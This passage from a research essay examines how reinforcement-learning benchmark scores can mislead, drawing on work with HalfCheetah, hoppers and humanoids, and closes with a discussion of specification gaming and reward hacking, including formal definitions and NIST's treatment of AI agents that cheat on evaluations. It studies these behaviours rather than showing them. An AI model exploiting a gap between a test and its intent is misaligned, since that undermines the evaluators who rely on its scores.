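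HalfCheetah has no survival bonus, so the oscillators' result there is harder to dismiss. With the triple budget, they reached a return of 4,003, or 83 percent of the registered reward threshold of 4,800. Even a cruder version, which swung all six joints at the same rate and with the same timing, reached 2,221.

SAC's return of 10,538 doesn't prove that it needed feedback, even though the oscillators scored far lower. The oscillators are set by only nineteen numbers, so they can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences of 6,000 torques. Replaying a recording of SAC's torques from the same starting state would produce the same return without feedback.

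There is also an objection to calling the oscillators open-loop. They produce desired angles, and a small servo at each joint turns these into torques:

torque = k_p × (desired angle − actual angle) − k_d × joint velocity

The servo uses feedback from the joint. Raffin and colleagues count it as part of the environment, because real robots usually come with such an interface. They add that the resulting torques look periodic, so further oscillators could perhaps replace the servo, but they leave this for later work. Until someone tries it, the experiment shows only that a half-cheetah can earn a return of 4,003 without sensing the tilt, height or speed of its torso, while the servo still senses the joint.

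### Sensors that a policy uses and does not need

Raffin and colleagues then added noise to the first sensor in each policy's input, fixed it at zero, or fixed it at a large constant value. SAC's returns dropped quickly, and the other learned policies also got worse. The oscillators were unaffected, as expected, because they don't use that sensor.

A second version of SAC, trained with noise on the same sensor, was much more robust to the fault, apparently because it had learned to ignore the reading. The ordinary SAC policy depended on a sensor it didn't need. If breaking a sensor lowers the return, then the policy uses feedback, but the task may not require it.

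Withholding a reading can show whether a task requires it. *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control* (2026) withheld velocity. On a task with two linked pendulums on a cart, 99.5 percent of attempts still reached the upright position at some point, but the time spent there fell from 8.88 seconds to 0.017 because the pendulums swung straight through. A score that only recorded whether they reached the upright position would not have shown this loss of control.

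A simulated humanoid lost far less, going from 6.74 seconds to 5.28. The study attributes this to contact with the ground, which absorbs energy and so steadies the body without help from the policy. This may also partly explain why an oscillator can drive a walking body at all. Some of the stability an observer attributes to a policy comes from the legs, friction and the floor.

### One push on HalfCheetah

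If a pattern of pure torques that repeats on a timer matched the oscillators' return of 2,400 on HalfCheetah, the half-cheetah would travel between 120 and 150 metres in 50 seconds, since the reward is 20 points per metre minus the control cost. A closed-loop policy with the same speed and control cost would also earn 2,400.

If the half-cheetah is knocked onto its back halfway through the episode, the open-loop pattern keeps moving the legs exactly as before. It has earned about 1,200 points by then. If the body makes no more forward progress, the pattern earns nothing further and loses up to 300 points in control cost, which leaves a return between 900 and 1,200. A closed-loop policy that took two seconds to get back on its feet would lose about 96 points and finish at about 2,300.

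Returns that were tied without the push differ by more than 1,000 points with it, but the standard task contains no pushes. Raffin and colleagues added pushes of 5 newtons in random directions, about 50 times per episode, and these lowered the oscillators' returns.

A policy may recover from a push without using feedback, because the body's mechanics can absorb a small one. A researcher can test for this by recording the policy's torques in an undisturbed episode, then running the policy and playing back the recording from the same start with the same push. If only the policy recovers, feedback made the difference. If both recover, the recovery did not depend on the policy's reaction. The test takes a handful of extra episodes per policy, far less computation than training.

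Closed-loop policies can also fail where a timer succeeds. Raffin and colleagues trained SAC and the oscillators on a simulated cat-sized robot with springs in its legs, then ran both on the real robot:

| | Speed in simulation | Speed on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 0.81 m/s | 0.04 m/s |
| Oscillators | 0.55 m/s | 0.36 m/s |

The reward was the distance covered, and SAC had a much higher return in simulation. On the real robot, its commands changed too rapidly for the motors to follow, and the robot barely moved. Varying the simulated physics during training might have prevented this, but Raffin and colleagues deliberately left out this usual step, so SAC's feedback was tuned to one simulator.

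### Starting upright every time

Closed-loop policies can be almost as inflexible as recordings if they always start in the same situation. In *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017) trained simple policies on an early version of the Gym tasks. Their linear policies earned high average returns of 3,651 on Hopper and 5,234 on Walker2d, close to the 3,668 and 5,594 of published neural networks. Yet a small push made the walker fall, and it couldn't get up. When the researchers turned a swimmer to face another way, it couldn't turn back.

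Rajeswaran and colleagues blame the design of the tasks. Each episode starts with the body upright and in a state close to normal walking, and on some bodies it ends soon after a fall. Training therefore collects plenty of data on walking and almost none on anything else. The policy reads its sensors at every step, but it has only learned how to respond to a narrow range of readings.

They redesigned the tasks so that the walker sometimes started lying on the ground and the swimmer faced in random directions. They removed the rules that ended episodes early, made some bodies heavier or weaker, and changed the rewards. The new reward for Hopper and Walker2d was

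v − 3 × (h − h*)² − 0.1 × ‖a‖²

with h as the height of the torso and h* as the desired height. The hopper now learned to get up before hopping on.

To find out which change helped, Rajeswaran and colleagues compared three kinds of training: with the rule that ends episodes early, without that rule but with the usual narrow range of starting states, and with varied starting states. They pushed each trained hopper and walker for half a second and measured how far it travelled. Training from varied starting states gave the best results. None of the policies had been trained with pushes, so their ability to recover came from the states they had practised in.

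Roboticists now use such variation routinely. According to Figure's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the company trained its walking policy on thousands of simulated robots at once, each with different physical properties, and exposed them to trips, slips and shoves. The company reports that the policy then worked on real robots without further tuning.

Scoring has also changed, with *SuperMimic*, a late-2026 project that trains a humanoid to follow recorded motions, counting failures alongside the return. An earlier system, SONIC, had a normalized return of 0.90 on 129,514 motions. By itself, that return could result from slightly inaccurate movement on every motion or total failure on one in ten. SONIC failed on 179 motions, about 0.14 percent, so the shortfall was nearly all inaccuracy. SuperMimic's policy failed on none and also ran on a real Unitree G1.

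A narrow range of starting positions still makes newer methods look better than they are. In *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), language models wrote programs to control a simulated four-legged robot. Claude Opus 4.6 kept it balanced for nearly two seconds, about as long as the test lasted. When the starting positions included some on the robot's back, the same model never got it to stand up.

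### A humanoid driven by language models

*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) scored success at everyday tasks instead of return from a locomotion reward. It gave language models control of a simulated Unitree G1 with a head camera and two three-fingered hands. The ten tasks included carrying a box to a shelf, watering plants and playing a melody on a toy piano. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 episodes, while Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43.

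In the test, each model had five practice episodes per task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then faced ten new scenes, each in a fresh run that started from those files. The models were therefore not trained on these tasks in the way PPO trains on HalfCheetah. Artificial Analysis reports no earlier training on the ten tasks by the models' developers. Exposure to similar problems is harder to rule out because, as Berman and colleagues note, classic reinforcement-learning tasks are common in the data used to train language models. For their own tests, they invented a pinball-like game that none of the models had seen.

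The 61 successes therefore measure how often a general-purpose model, after a little practice, can get a robot to finish a job in an unfamiliar room. They are weak evidence of how well a training method maximizes a reward. They are better evidence of feedback control than a HalfCheetah return is, because the room, layout and task details change every time, and replaying commands recorded in practice would send the robot to the wrong shelf.

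The models had feedback about where things were, but keeping a humanoid upright takes much faster feedback. Every model still walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode. Yet in July, Berman and colleagues had found that language models couldn't control a humanoid without a pretrained policy to move its joints, and none of their models got a collapsed G1 to stand up. A ready-made walking controller may have kept the robot on its feet in November, in which case the models deserve credit for steering. The success rate would be the same if they had written their own walking code in five practice episodes, which would be a remarkable advance.

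Berman and colleagues' navigation tests for the four-legged robot separate planning from feedback more clearly. In all of them, a pretrained policy handles the walking. In one test, the model gets a map but no camera images and has to give all its commands in advance, which is open-loop control, so a good plan is enough to pass. In another, the experimenters secretly corrupt the commands, so the model has to use feedback to detect that the robot is drifting off its route and correct for it.

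## What a higher score shows about progress in reinforcement learning

When a new training method earns a higher return than older ones, its designers usually present the result as progress. They could mean any of three things:

1. The method maximizes this particular objective better than its rivals do.
2. It would also do better on new problems.
3. It produces better controllers.

One of these claims can be true while another is false. The cartwheeling half-cheetahs supported the claim about maximizing the objective, but their gait has no practical use. The oscillators that swung each joint on a timer scored lower than SAC in simulation, yet they moved a real robot nine times as fast as SAC did.

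To show that a method maximizes an objective better, researchers need repeated runs on the same coded task, with equal tuning budgets. To show that the advantage carries over to other problems, they need to test the method on problems that played no part in the tuning. To show that the method produces better controllers, they have to test the policies themselves, for example by applying pushes or running them on hardware.

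Much of the evidence for progress in reinforcement learning still comes from the old locomotion tasks. Chang, Henaff and colleagues tested their method on Gym's tasks alongside newer ones in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Ding, Liu and colleagues used HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Ant, Humanoid and Hopper in *CFG-Policy* (October 2026) to show that their method learns better from rewards.

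### Five runs per method

During training, CFG-Policy mixes a fixed policy that has already learned to explore with a second policy that learns from the task's reward. Ding and colleagues added it to two existing methods, QSM and QVPO, and trained every version five times on each task.

The table gives QVPO's mean return and standard deviation. The last column is the standard error of the difference, √(s₁²/5 + s₂²/5), where s₁ and s₂ are the two standard deviations. A difference of less than about two standard errors could easily be due to chance.

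| Task | QVPO | QVPO with CFG-Policy | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 11,166 ± 5,076 | 12,990 ± 1,993 | 1,824 | 2,439 |
| Walker2d | 5,220 ± 689 | 5,692 ± 413 | 472 | 359 |
| Ant | 7,129 ± 61 | 7,374 ± 45 | 245 | 34 |
| Humanoid | 6,612 ± 214 | 7,041 ± 385 | 429 | 197 |
| Hopper | 3,727 ± 176 | 3,871 ± 192 | 144 | 117 |

The largest gain, 16.3 percent on HalfCheetah, is smaller than its standard error, while the 3.4 percent gain on Ant is seven times its standard error. The results are more convincing together, because CFG-Policy did better in all ten comparisons, five with QVPO and five with QSM. If it made no difference and the comparisons were independent, that would happen about one time in a thousand. Ding and colleagues therefore have good evidence of an improvement on this group of tasks, but weak evidence of its size on HalfCheetah.

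Percentages are also a poor measure of improvement because a return has no natural zero. Ding and colleagues report a gain of about 6.5 percent on Humanoid. If the humanoid stays up for the full episode, 5,000 points of each score come from the survival bonus, and the rest rises from 1,612 to 2,041, or by 27 percent. For QSM on Ant, they list a rise from −24 to 1,425 as an improvement of more than 6,000 percent.

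Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, a paper on the limits of benchmarking, point out that highly cited studies in this field often use one, three or five runs. To find out how many are enough, they ran each of eight algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 small classic problems and treated the results as the true performance. Then they drew small samples from these runs, as if each sample were a separate study.

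Jordan and colleagues conclude that researchers should not rely on the usual confidence intervals with fewer than 100 runs of each algorithm on each problem. Telling the best algorithm from close rivals could take hundreds or thousands of runs. These figures apply to a score that combines many problems. A gap as clear as the one on Ant takes far fewer runs to detect, but many published gains are closer to the less clear one on Hopper.

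More runs don't help if one method was tuned more than the other. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, gives an example from Atari games. A method called SimPLe seemed to beat an older one, Rainbow, at learning from about two hours of play, but Rainbow was significantly stronger once another group tuned it properly. For CFG-Policy, an equal budget would have to include the experience used for the exploring policy before the main training began.

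Castro also points out that most methods do not maximize the reported score. They train on a discounted sum, in which a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one. With γ = 0.99, a common setting, a metre that the half-cheetah covers five seconds from now counts for 37 percent of a metre it covers now, but the benchmark counts both equally. A method could therefore maximize its own objective better than another method does and still score lower on the benchmark.

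### Learning fast on one tuned problem

Researchers often claim that a method is sample-efficient, meaning that it needs few episodes to reach a given return. Mania and colleagues argue that sample efficiency means little when it is measured on one problem. In computer science, an algorithm's running time is meaningful only over a family of problems, or when the set of allowed algorithms is restricted. Otherwise, the fastest algorithm for HalfCheetah is a program that needs no episodes because it already contains the 102 weights of a good policy, even though it is useless for any other body.

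Nobody submits such a program, but tuning a method on the test problem is a step towards it. Mania and colleagues' method, for example, has an option to keep only the best b of the N random directions. Setting b equal to N turns the option off, so a version tuned with it can't do worse on the same runs than one without it. With the option, the episodes needed to reach the threshold fell from 89,600 to 24,000 on Walker2d and from 60,533 to 20,800 on Ant.

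These counts leave out the episodes used to try other settings. Mania and colleagues ask whether a fair count should include them, and note that most rival methods have far more settings to tune. Someone with a new robot would need episodes to find good settings as well as for the final run.

The Walker2d figure also depended on the seeds. All three seeds used for tuning reached the threshold, but only 20 percent of new seeds did. If each seed had a 20 percent chance, all three would succeed less than 1 percent of the time. More likely, Mania and colleagues had picked settings that suited those three seeds, as their procedure required.

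They recommend tuning on some problems and evaluating on others. For these problems, they suggest the linear quadratic regulator, a standard control task with linear physics and a quadratic cost. Researchers can generate unlimited versions at any level of difficulty, and they understand the problem well when the physics is known. The task involves no legs or contact with the floor, so success on it would be little evidence that a method can handle walking, but it would show whether the method stays efficient when the problem changes.

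### The same hopper in two benchmarks

Voelcker and colleagues tested whether success on one benchmark carries over to a very similar one. OpenAI's Gym and DeepMind's Control Suite both have a one-legged hopper that must hop forward. DeepMind's version has an extra joint in the torso and keeps the reward per step between 0 and 1. It also continues the episode after a fall, so a fallen hopper receives no more reward unless it gets up before time runs out.

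The experiments covered three reward-based methods, with 30 seeds each. SAC learns a policy directly from experience, while MBPO and ALM also learn to predict what the body will do. The experiments also included a version of Gym's hopper without the termination rule, to test how much that rule matters.

| Method | Gym | Gym without early termination | DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | solves the task | similar return | struggles |
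| MBPO | as good as SAC or better | struggles | no reward |
| ALM | as good as SAC or better | similar return | no reward |

A researcher would conclude from Gym's hopper that learning to predict the body's movements is at least as good as learning without predictions, but from DeepMind's hopper that it fails completely. The termination rule can't explain the whole difference, because ALM did about as well on Gym without the rule.

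Tuning might explain some of it, because all the methods had been published with results on Gym, and Voelcker and colleagues kept the published settings. Their moderate tuning of MBPO and ALM on DeepMind's hopper failed, but a longer search might have found settings that work. Finding them would vindicate the methods but not the claim that a good Gym score predicts success elsewhere, because a user with a new problem would have to do the same search.

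The two hoppers have different numbers of joints, so a defender of the benchmarks could say they are different tasks. Voelcker and colleagues anticipate this objection and answer that researchers choose a hopper because it is supposed to represent legged robots in general. If two hoppers lead to opposite conclusions, "legged robot" is not a useful category for predicting which method will work. They contrast this with image recognition, where the ranking of methods on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, has held up better. Their experiment covers only one kind of body, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen.

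They also tested DIAYN, a method that learns without a task reward. DIAYN trains one policy to perform a set of skills, while a second network predicts from the body's state which skill is in use. The policy gets more reward when the prediction is right, so it learns skills that are easy to tell apart. The skills learned in the original DIAYN study included various dynamic movements on a hopper whose episodes ended when it fell.

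Voelcker and colleagues trained DIAYN to produce 20 skills on DeepMind's hopper. In almost all of the eight they display, the hopper moved straight into a fixed position and stayed there. The second network can recognize a fixed position very easily, so DIAYN was maximizing its own objective well. The termination rule had apparently caused much of the movement that made the original skills impressive. This part of the study relies on visual inspection, not measurement, but the difference between hopping and lying still is easy to see.

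### Changed rankings on more than 50 tasks

In a wider comparison from 2026, Chang and colleagues tested eight methods on more than 50 tasks from Gym, the Control Suite and HumanoidBench, with ten seeds per task. The table shows the average scores of four methods and their ranks among the eight. The Gym scores are relative to an older method, TD3, so they are not comparable with the other columns.

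| Method | Gym | Control Suite | HumanoidBench without hands | HumanoidBench with hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRS.Q | 1.54 (1st) | 0.81 (5th) | 0.59 (1st) | 0.58 (1st) |
| SimbaV2 | 1.44 (3rd) | 0.84 (tied 2nd) | 0.38 (8th) | 0.18 (8th) |
| BMPC | 0.54 (7th) | 0.86 (1st) | 0.40 (7th) | 0.38 (tied 3rd) |
| TD-MPC2 | 0.41 (8th) | 0.78 (6th) | 0.58 (2nd) | 0.22 (7th) |

SimbaV2 scored 3.5 times as much as TD-MPC2 on Gym, but TD-MPC2 scored 1.5 times as much as SimbaV2 on HumanoidBench without hands. In both comparisons, the confidence intervals are far apart, so chance is not a good explanation. Gym, which has been in use the longest, would have been a poor guide to the best method for the humanoids.

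Even the effect of a single design choice depended on the benchmark. When Chang and colleagues added planning to MR.Q, which normally takes its actions straight from a policy, its score fell from 1.46 to 0.67 on Gym but rose from 0.31 to 0.38 on HumanoidBench with hands. A paper that tested planning on only one of these benchmarks could have reported it as a mistake or an advance, depending on which one it used.

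Chang and colleagues' own method, MRS.Q, did best on three of the four groups of tasks with one fixed group of settings. This is much better evidence for a general advantage than a record on HalfCheetah would be. It would be stronger still if they had held out some of the tasks while designing the method. Castro recommends tuning on one set of problems and evaluating on another, and observes that this has become less common in work on Atari games. There, too, the choice of games can dramatically change how two well-known methods, DQN and Rainbow, compare.

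Castro also suggests avoiding misleading problems by using ones that reinforcement learning researchers did not design. Professional game designers made the Atari games for people to enjoy, so researchers had no chance to write a faulty reward or one that favours their own methods. Gym's locomotion tasks do badly by this standard because their rewards were written for research.

### High returns that theory does not explain

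A good theory of why a method works could make up for a lack of test problems, because researchers could use it to predict where else the method should succeed. In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2018), Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues checked whether PPO and TRPO work for the reasons their designers gave.

Both are policy-gradient methods. At each update, they estimate the gradient, the direction of change in the policy's weights that raises the return fastest. A typical estimate uses about 2,000 steps of experience. Ilyas and colleagues compared such estimates with a much better one from ten million steps. On Humanoid, the match was poor and worsened as training progressed. The correlation was sometimes zero or negative, even though the policies kept improving.

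They found similar problems in two other parts of the methods:

- A second network predicts how much reward will follow from each state, and its predictions are supposed to make the gradient estimates less noisy. On Walker2d, they were off by about 50 percent. They reduced the noise only a little, yet without them the policies earned almost ten times less.
- PPO and TRPO maximize a substitute for the return that is easier to work with. Late in training on Humanoid, updates that raised the substitute often lowered the true return. For PPO, this happened even when Ilyas and colleagues used far more experience than usual.

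The high returns need not have been luck, because many noisy steps can add up to steady progress if they point the right way on average. Ilyas and colleagues accept that the estimates may still carry useful information. But a high return shows only that the whole procedure worked on this body. It doesn't confirm the explanation of why it worked, so that explanation is a weak basis for expecting success on another body.

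Jordan and colleagues similarly conclude that benchmarks in general can show which algorithm worked well but not why. Of the 144 non-theoretical reinforcement learning papers they examined from NeurIPS 2022, 131 compared performance on benchmarks, and only 51 included an experiment designed to find out how an algorithm works.

One experiment uses a small maze of four rooms with two goals. The nearer goal is ten steps from the start and worth 5 points, while the farther one is 17 steps away and worth 10. The experiment measured how far each policy was from the best possible one across the whole maze, rather than only the return from the usual starting point. Methods that often restarted the program in rarely visited places improved the policy over a larger area, although none came close to the best possible policy.

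This result is more useful for a new problem than a ranking would be, because it gives a reason to expect varied starting states to help elsewhere. It agrees with the earlier finding that hoppers and walkers trained from varied starting states coped best with pushes.

### Two methods, two rewards and two good walks

Better controllers are harder to infer from a score, because someone has to write the reward, and a reward that suits one method may not suit another. The gaits that Seo and colleagues got from PPO and FastTD3 on the Unitree G1, in a simulator called MuJoCo Playground, make a two-by-two comparison:

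| | Reward tuned for PPO | Reward tuned for FastTD3 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | natural walk | slow training and a walk too slow to use |
| FastTD3 | abrupt arm movements, unfit for a real robot | smooth, stable walk |

Only the matched pairs produced an acceptable walk. If Q is the quality of a gait, R₁ the reward tuned for PPO and R₂ the reward tuned for FastTD3, then

Q(PPO, R₁) > Q(FastTD3, R₁), but Q(PPO, R₂) < Q(FastTD3, R₂)

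We therefore can't say whether PPO or FastTD3 produces the better controller without specifying the reward. Comparing returns across rewards doesn't settle the question either, because the same walk scores differently under R₂, which has stronger penalties.

The simulator is also part of the combination. Robot developers usually train a policy in simulation, try it on the robot, correct the simulator where it differs from the robot, and train again. They may also change the reward to prevent movements that work in the simulator but not on the robot. After several rounds, the result depends on the method, the reward and the simulator, and replacing any of them can worsen it. A high score with one combination therefore doesn't show that the method will score well in another.

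Seo and colleagues kept the PPO-tuned reward for their other comparisons in simulation. In MuJoCo Playground, FastTD3 learned faster than PPO under this reward, the same one that led to the G1's flailing arms. FastTD3 can therefore be better at maximizing that reward and still produce the worse walk.

The comparison is limited because Seo and colleagues judged the gaits by watching them, as the students did with Puppeteer's videos, and did so for one robot. They had also designed FastTD3 and tuned its reward. PPO might have produced a good walk under the stricter reward if someone had put the same effort into tuning its settings. The experiment shows that the choice of reward can reverse which method is judged better, but it does not show that every method needs its own reward.

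A later study by several of the same researchers suggests that a shared reward can work. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) used fewer than ten reward terms, where many projects use more than 20, and kept them nearly identical for two humanoids and three methods: PPO, FastTD3 and FastSAC. The terms cover following a commanded speed, staying upright, lifting the feet, not crossing them, and avoiding extreme or jerky movements. According to the study, these terms were enough for robust walking with all three methods.

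This reward still includes a lot of guidance on how to walk, and the training procedure adds more by encouraging symmetrical steps. But every method uses the same reward, which removes one obstacle to a fair comparison.

The study also tests the controllers harder than Gym does. The simulated robots walk on rough ground, with varying mass and friction, and are pushed every five to ten seconds, or every one to three seconds in a stricter version. FastSAC and FastTD3 learned to follow commands under these conditions within 15 minutes on one graphics card, while PPO struggled with the stronger pushes. Some of the policies then ran on real robots, including one that danced for more than two minutes.

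A higher score here is good evidence of a better controller, because a policy that can't recover from pushes will score badly. It is weaker evidence that FastSAC and FastTD3 are better than PPO in general, because the comparison was by training time and PPO might catch up if it ran longer.

### What a paper should report

A paper that makes a claim about one objective should give the exact version of the task, the length of training, and the discount factors used for training and evaluation. It should state how many settings its authors tried for each method and how many episodes that took. It should report returns from new seeds, show every run, and give the uncertainty in the difference between methods. If any runs crashed the simulator, it should explain how they were counted. Jordan and colleagues also recommend that researchers soften their claims about rankings when they can't do enough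 runs. A result from five seeds can then be used to show what is possible.

To support a claim about new problems, researchers should list the problems used for tuning and, separately, those used for evaluation, and fix the settings before evaluation starts. They should report results for each task, because an average can hide a complete failure like the one on DeepMind's hopper. They should also say which kinds of problem they expect the method to suit, and why. *Position* (2026), a paper about systems that keep learning after deployment, recommends building benchmarks from defined characteristics of the problems they represent. For locomotion, these might include whether a fall ends the episode, how long a better gait takes to increase the reward, and how much the body depends on contact with the floor. Researchers could then vary one characteristic at a time and show where the method stops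 working.

A paper that makes a claim about controllers should include the full reward and describe how its authors chose it, including which method they were watching when they adjusted it. They should test the policies with pushes, longer episodes and unfamiliar starting positions, then in a second simulator or on a real robot. Videos should show typical runs as well as the best one. If the methods were tuned with different rewards, the paper should also report how each method performs when trained with the other's reward. Running every combination of two methods and two rewards with ten seeds each takes 40 training runs, or ten hours on one graphics card at 15 minutes per run.

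## When an exploit gait counts as specification gaming

A paper can report all of this about a cartwheel without settling whether the cartwheel is specification gaming. Krakovna and colleagues use that term for behaviour that meets an objective as written but misses the intended outcome. Their everyday example is a student who copies a classmate's answers to get credit for homework. Many researchers call this reward hacking.

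An exploit gait counts as specification gaming only if it scores well on the stated objective and fails to achieve what somebody wanted. Anyone can check the score by computing the return, but checking the intention requires knowing whose it is. The people who designed HalfCheetah, the researchers who report scores on it, and the people who want a walking robot may all want different things.

### Whose intention counts

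The cartwheel counts as specification gaming under the Farama Foundation's written description, which specifies running. The designers' reward formula rewards only speed, but the task is based on earlier work on a robot that learns to run, which suggests that they intended running.

Zhang and colleagues also describe the task as running to the right as fast as possible. They expected the half-cheetah to learn to move right, then walk, then run, and the rolling surprised them. They were testing whether automatic tuning raises the return, which it did, and for that purpose the rolling gait was not gaming. Four of them later called the same gait exploitative, with real-world performance in mind. The two judgements are compatible because a researcher can use the same score for two purposes with different requirements.

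If someone wanted a robot to walk, trained it with HalfCheetah's reward, and got a robot that cartwheels, that would be specification gaming, because the reward was their attempt to ask for walking. If the same person only sees a video of Zhang and colleagues' half-cheetah, the gait is useless to them, but calling it gaming makes little sense because they had no part in specifying the task.

A user can also write the intention into the code. *Heteroscedastic Bayesian Optimisation for Stochastic Model Predictive Control*, a 2020 study of controller tuning, found that the half-cheetah tended to turn upside down as it sped up. The study changed the reward to subtract the torso's inclination and ended a run when the torso tipped more than a quarter-turn either way. A cartwheel earns very little under that objective, so it would be an ordinary failure rather than specification gaming.

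NIST, the US standards institute, holds that the evaluator's intent is what counts for the validity of a language model test, whether or not the model understood that intent. A model's willingness to violate the spirit of its instructions is a separate issue.

The same rule applies to gaits if the evaluator is whoever draws a conclusion from the score. The cartwheel then counts as specification gaming if the conclusion is about running, but not if it is about return.

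### Two formal definitions

A mathematical definition has to replace the intention with something one can calculate. The usual replacement is a second reward function, called the true reward, which scores a policy by what people want. The coded reward is then a proxy for it. Below, J(π, R) is the average reward per step that policy π earns under reward R. (The papers that propose the definitions also discount later rewards, which makes no difference to the example.)

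Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare the order in which two rewards rank policies. Rewards R₁ and R₂ are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

J(π, R₁) < J(π′, R₁) and J(π, R₂) > J(π′, R₂)

Two rewards R₁ and R₂ are hackable if the policy set contains policies π and π′ such that R₁ ranks π′ higher and R₂ ranks π higher. If the set contains no such pair, the rewards are unhackable, and switching to a policy with a higher proxy reward never lowers the true reward.

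Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from a base policy, which stands for the kind of behaviour a designer has in mind when writing a reward. The coded reward counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward R over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy π, optimized for the proxy, earns less true reward than the base policy:

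J(π, R) < J(π_base, R)

One example from Laidlaw and colleagues is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars regulate the flow of human drivers. As long as the self-driving cars drive roughly as people do, a higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. When the researchers trained these cars to maximize average speed, the cars blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved freely while traffic on the ramps stood still. The true reward, the negative of total commute time, fell from −2,280 to −57,380.

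To apply both definitions to the half-cheetah, we need candidates for the true goal. One is forward speed, however the body moves. Another is speed on the feet, which counts speed only while the torso is within a quarter-turn of its starting angle. The angle doesn't reset after a full turn, so no speed counts after the body has rolled over.

The table leaves out the control cost. The speeds for running and cartwheeling are rounded from the tuning experiment, and the other numbers are invented for illustration. The 0.1 is based on the assumption that the cartwheeling half-cheetah covers five metres on its feet before its first roll, in a 50-second episode.

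| Policy | Coded reward | Goal: forward speed | Goal: speed on the feet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Cartwheeling | 50 | 50 | 0.1 |
| Sliding on its back | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Suppose the true goal is forward speed. The coded reward then ranks the policies in the same order as the goal, so the two are unhackable on this set of policies. With running as the base policy, cartwheeling earns 50 to running's 10, so it isn't hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition either.

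If the true goal is speed on the feet, both conclusions reverse, even though the gait, the simulator and the return are unchanged. The coded reward ranks cartwheeling above running and the goal ranks it below, so the pair is hackable. Cartwheeling now earns 0.1 against 10, so it is reward hacking.

While the half-cheetah runs, the two goals give identical scores, and the coded reward has a correlation of 1 with both. A designer who had seen only running could not have told from the data which goal the reward represented. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that raising a perfectly correlated proxy is guaranteed to raise the true reward, but only for policies that stay within the states the base policy visits. The guarantee does not cover a cartwheel, which leaves those states on its first turn.

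Even researchers who don't care about posture may have a goal that differs from the coded reward, such as speed under accurate physics. If a replay with shorter physics steps cut the cartwheel's speed from 50 to 8 metres per second, the cartwheel would be hacking for them too. Dharna and colleagues separate flaws in the reward from flaws in the environment, but call the boundary fuzzy because the reward and environment together specify the task. These definitions apply whichever of the two is flawed.

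### What the verdicts depend on

The true goal also needs careful wording, or it could reward the cartwheels it was meant to exclude. Suppose it ignored full turns when measuring the torso's angle, so that speed counted whenever the torso was within a quarter-turn of level. A body that cartwheels at a steady rate is in that range half the time. It would score 25, compared with 10 for running, and would not count as hacking under either definition.

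Whether a gait counts as hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition also depends on the base policy. Suppose the base policy takes random actions that keep the half-cheetah upright but move it nowhere on average. It scores 0 for speed on the feet, so the cartwheel's 0.1 is an improvement and doesn't count as hacking, although someone who wanted a running half-cheetah would be just as disappointed. Choosing a base policy means deciding what performance people were entitled to expect, which is again a question of intention.

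Skalse and colleagues' verdict depends on the set of policies. For example, compare forward speed with the reward for DeepMind's cheetah, which stops growing at 10 metres per second:

| Policy | Forward speed | Capped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 0 | 0 |
| Running | 10 | 1 |
| Cartwheeling | 50 | 1 |
| Standing still or cartwheeling, by coin toss | 25 | 0.5 |

Without the last row, the two rewards are unhackable because they never rank two policies in opposite orders. The last policy either stands still or cartwheels, depending on a coin toss at the start of each episode. It scores higher than running on forward speed but lower on the capped reward, so adding it makes the two rewards hackable.

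Skalse and colleagues consider environments with finitely many states and actions, and policies that may choose actions at random. They prove that two rewards are unhackable over the set of all such policies only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. Almost any simplification of a goal is therefore hackable. Laidlaw and colleagues consider this definition of hackability too restrictive, and Skalse and colleagues call it "arguably too strict". Skalse and colleagues suggest ignoring reversals in which the true reward differs by less than some threshold. That would excuse a slightly slower run that saves torque, but not a drop in true reward from 10 to 0.1.

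Hackable rewards don't always lead to hacking. When Zhang and colleagues tuned the planner with backtracking, the whole population of half-cheetahs learned to run, although the coded reward had the same gap. Skalse and colleagues' definition describes the task, so one still has to examine the trained policy to find out whether it exploited the gap.

### Why local optima don't belong on the list

A half-cheetah sliding on its back looks as wrong as one cartwheeling, but sliding does worse than running by the coded reward and by both goals. The score therefore ranks it correctly, and a researcher who picked the policy with the highest return would discard it. The slide doesn't mislead anyone about what the benchmark measures.

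Skalse and colleagues' definition handles this case well, because sliding and running rank in the same order under every column of the table. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, read literally, does not. Training optimized the sliding policy for the proxy, and it earns 3 while the base policy earns 10, so it would count as reward hacking even if forward speed were the true goal and the search had simply got stuck. Requiring the policy to also beat the base policy on the coded reward would fix this, since cartwheeling meets that condition and sliding doesn't.

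Collections of specification gaming shouldn't include Irpan's half-cheetah, which runs on its back, or the hopping humanoids from slow training runs unless someone shows that these gaits outscored the ordinary one. Including them mixes cases where the optimizer got stuck on a poor gait with cases where it found a high-scoring loophole, which exaggerates how often optimization finds loopholes.

### How evaluators score a run that exploits the test

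People who test language models also have to decide how to treat a high score reached by an unintended route. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* describes the experience of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of NIST that tests AI models. It defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how it is implemented, in a way that undermines the measurement.

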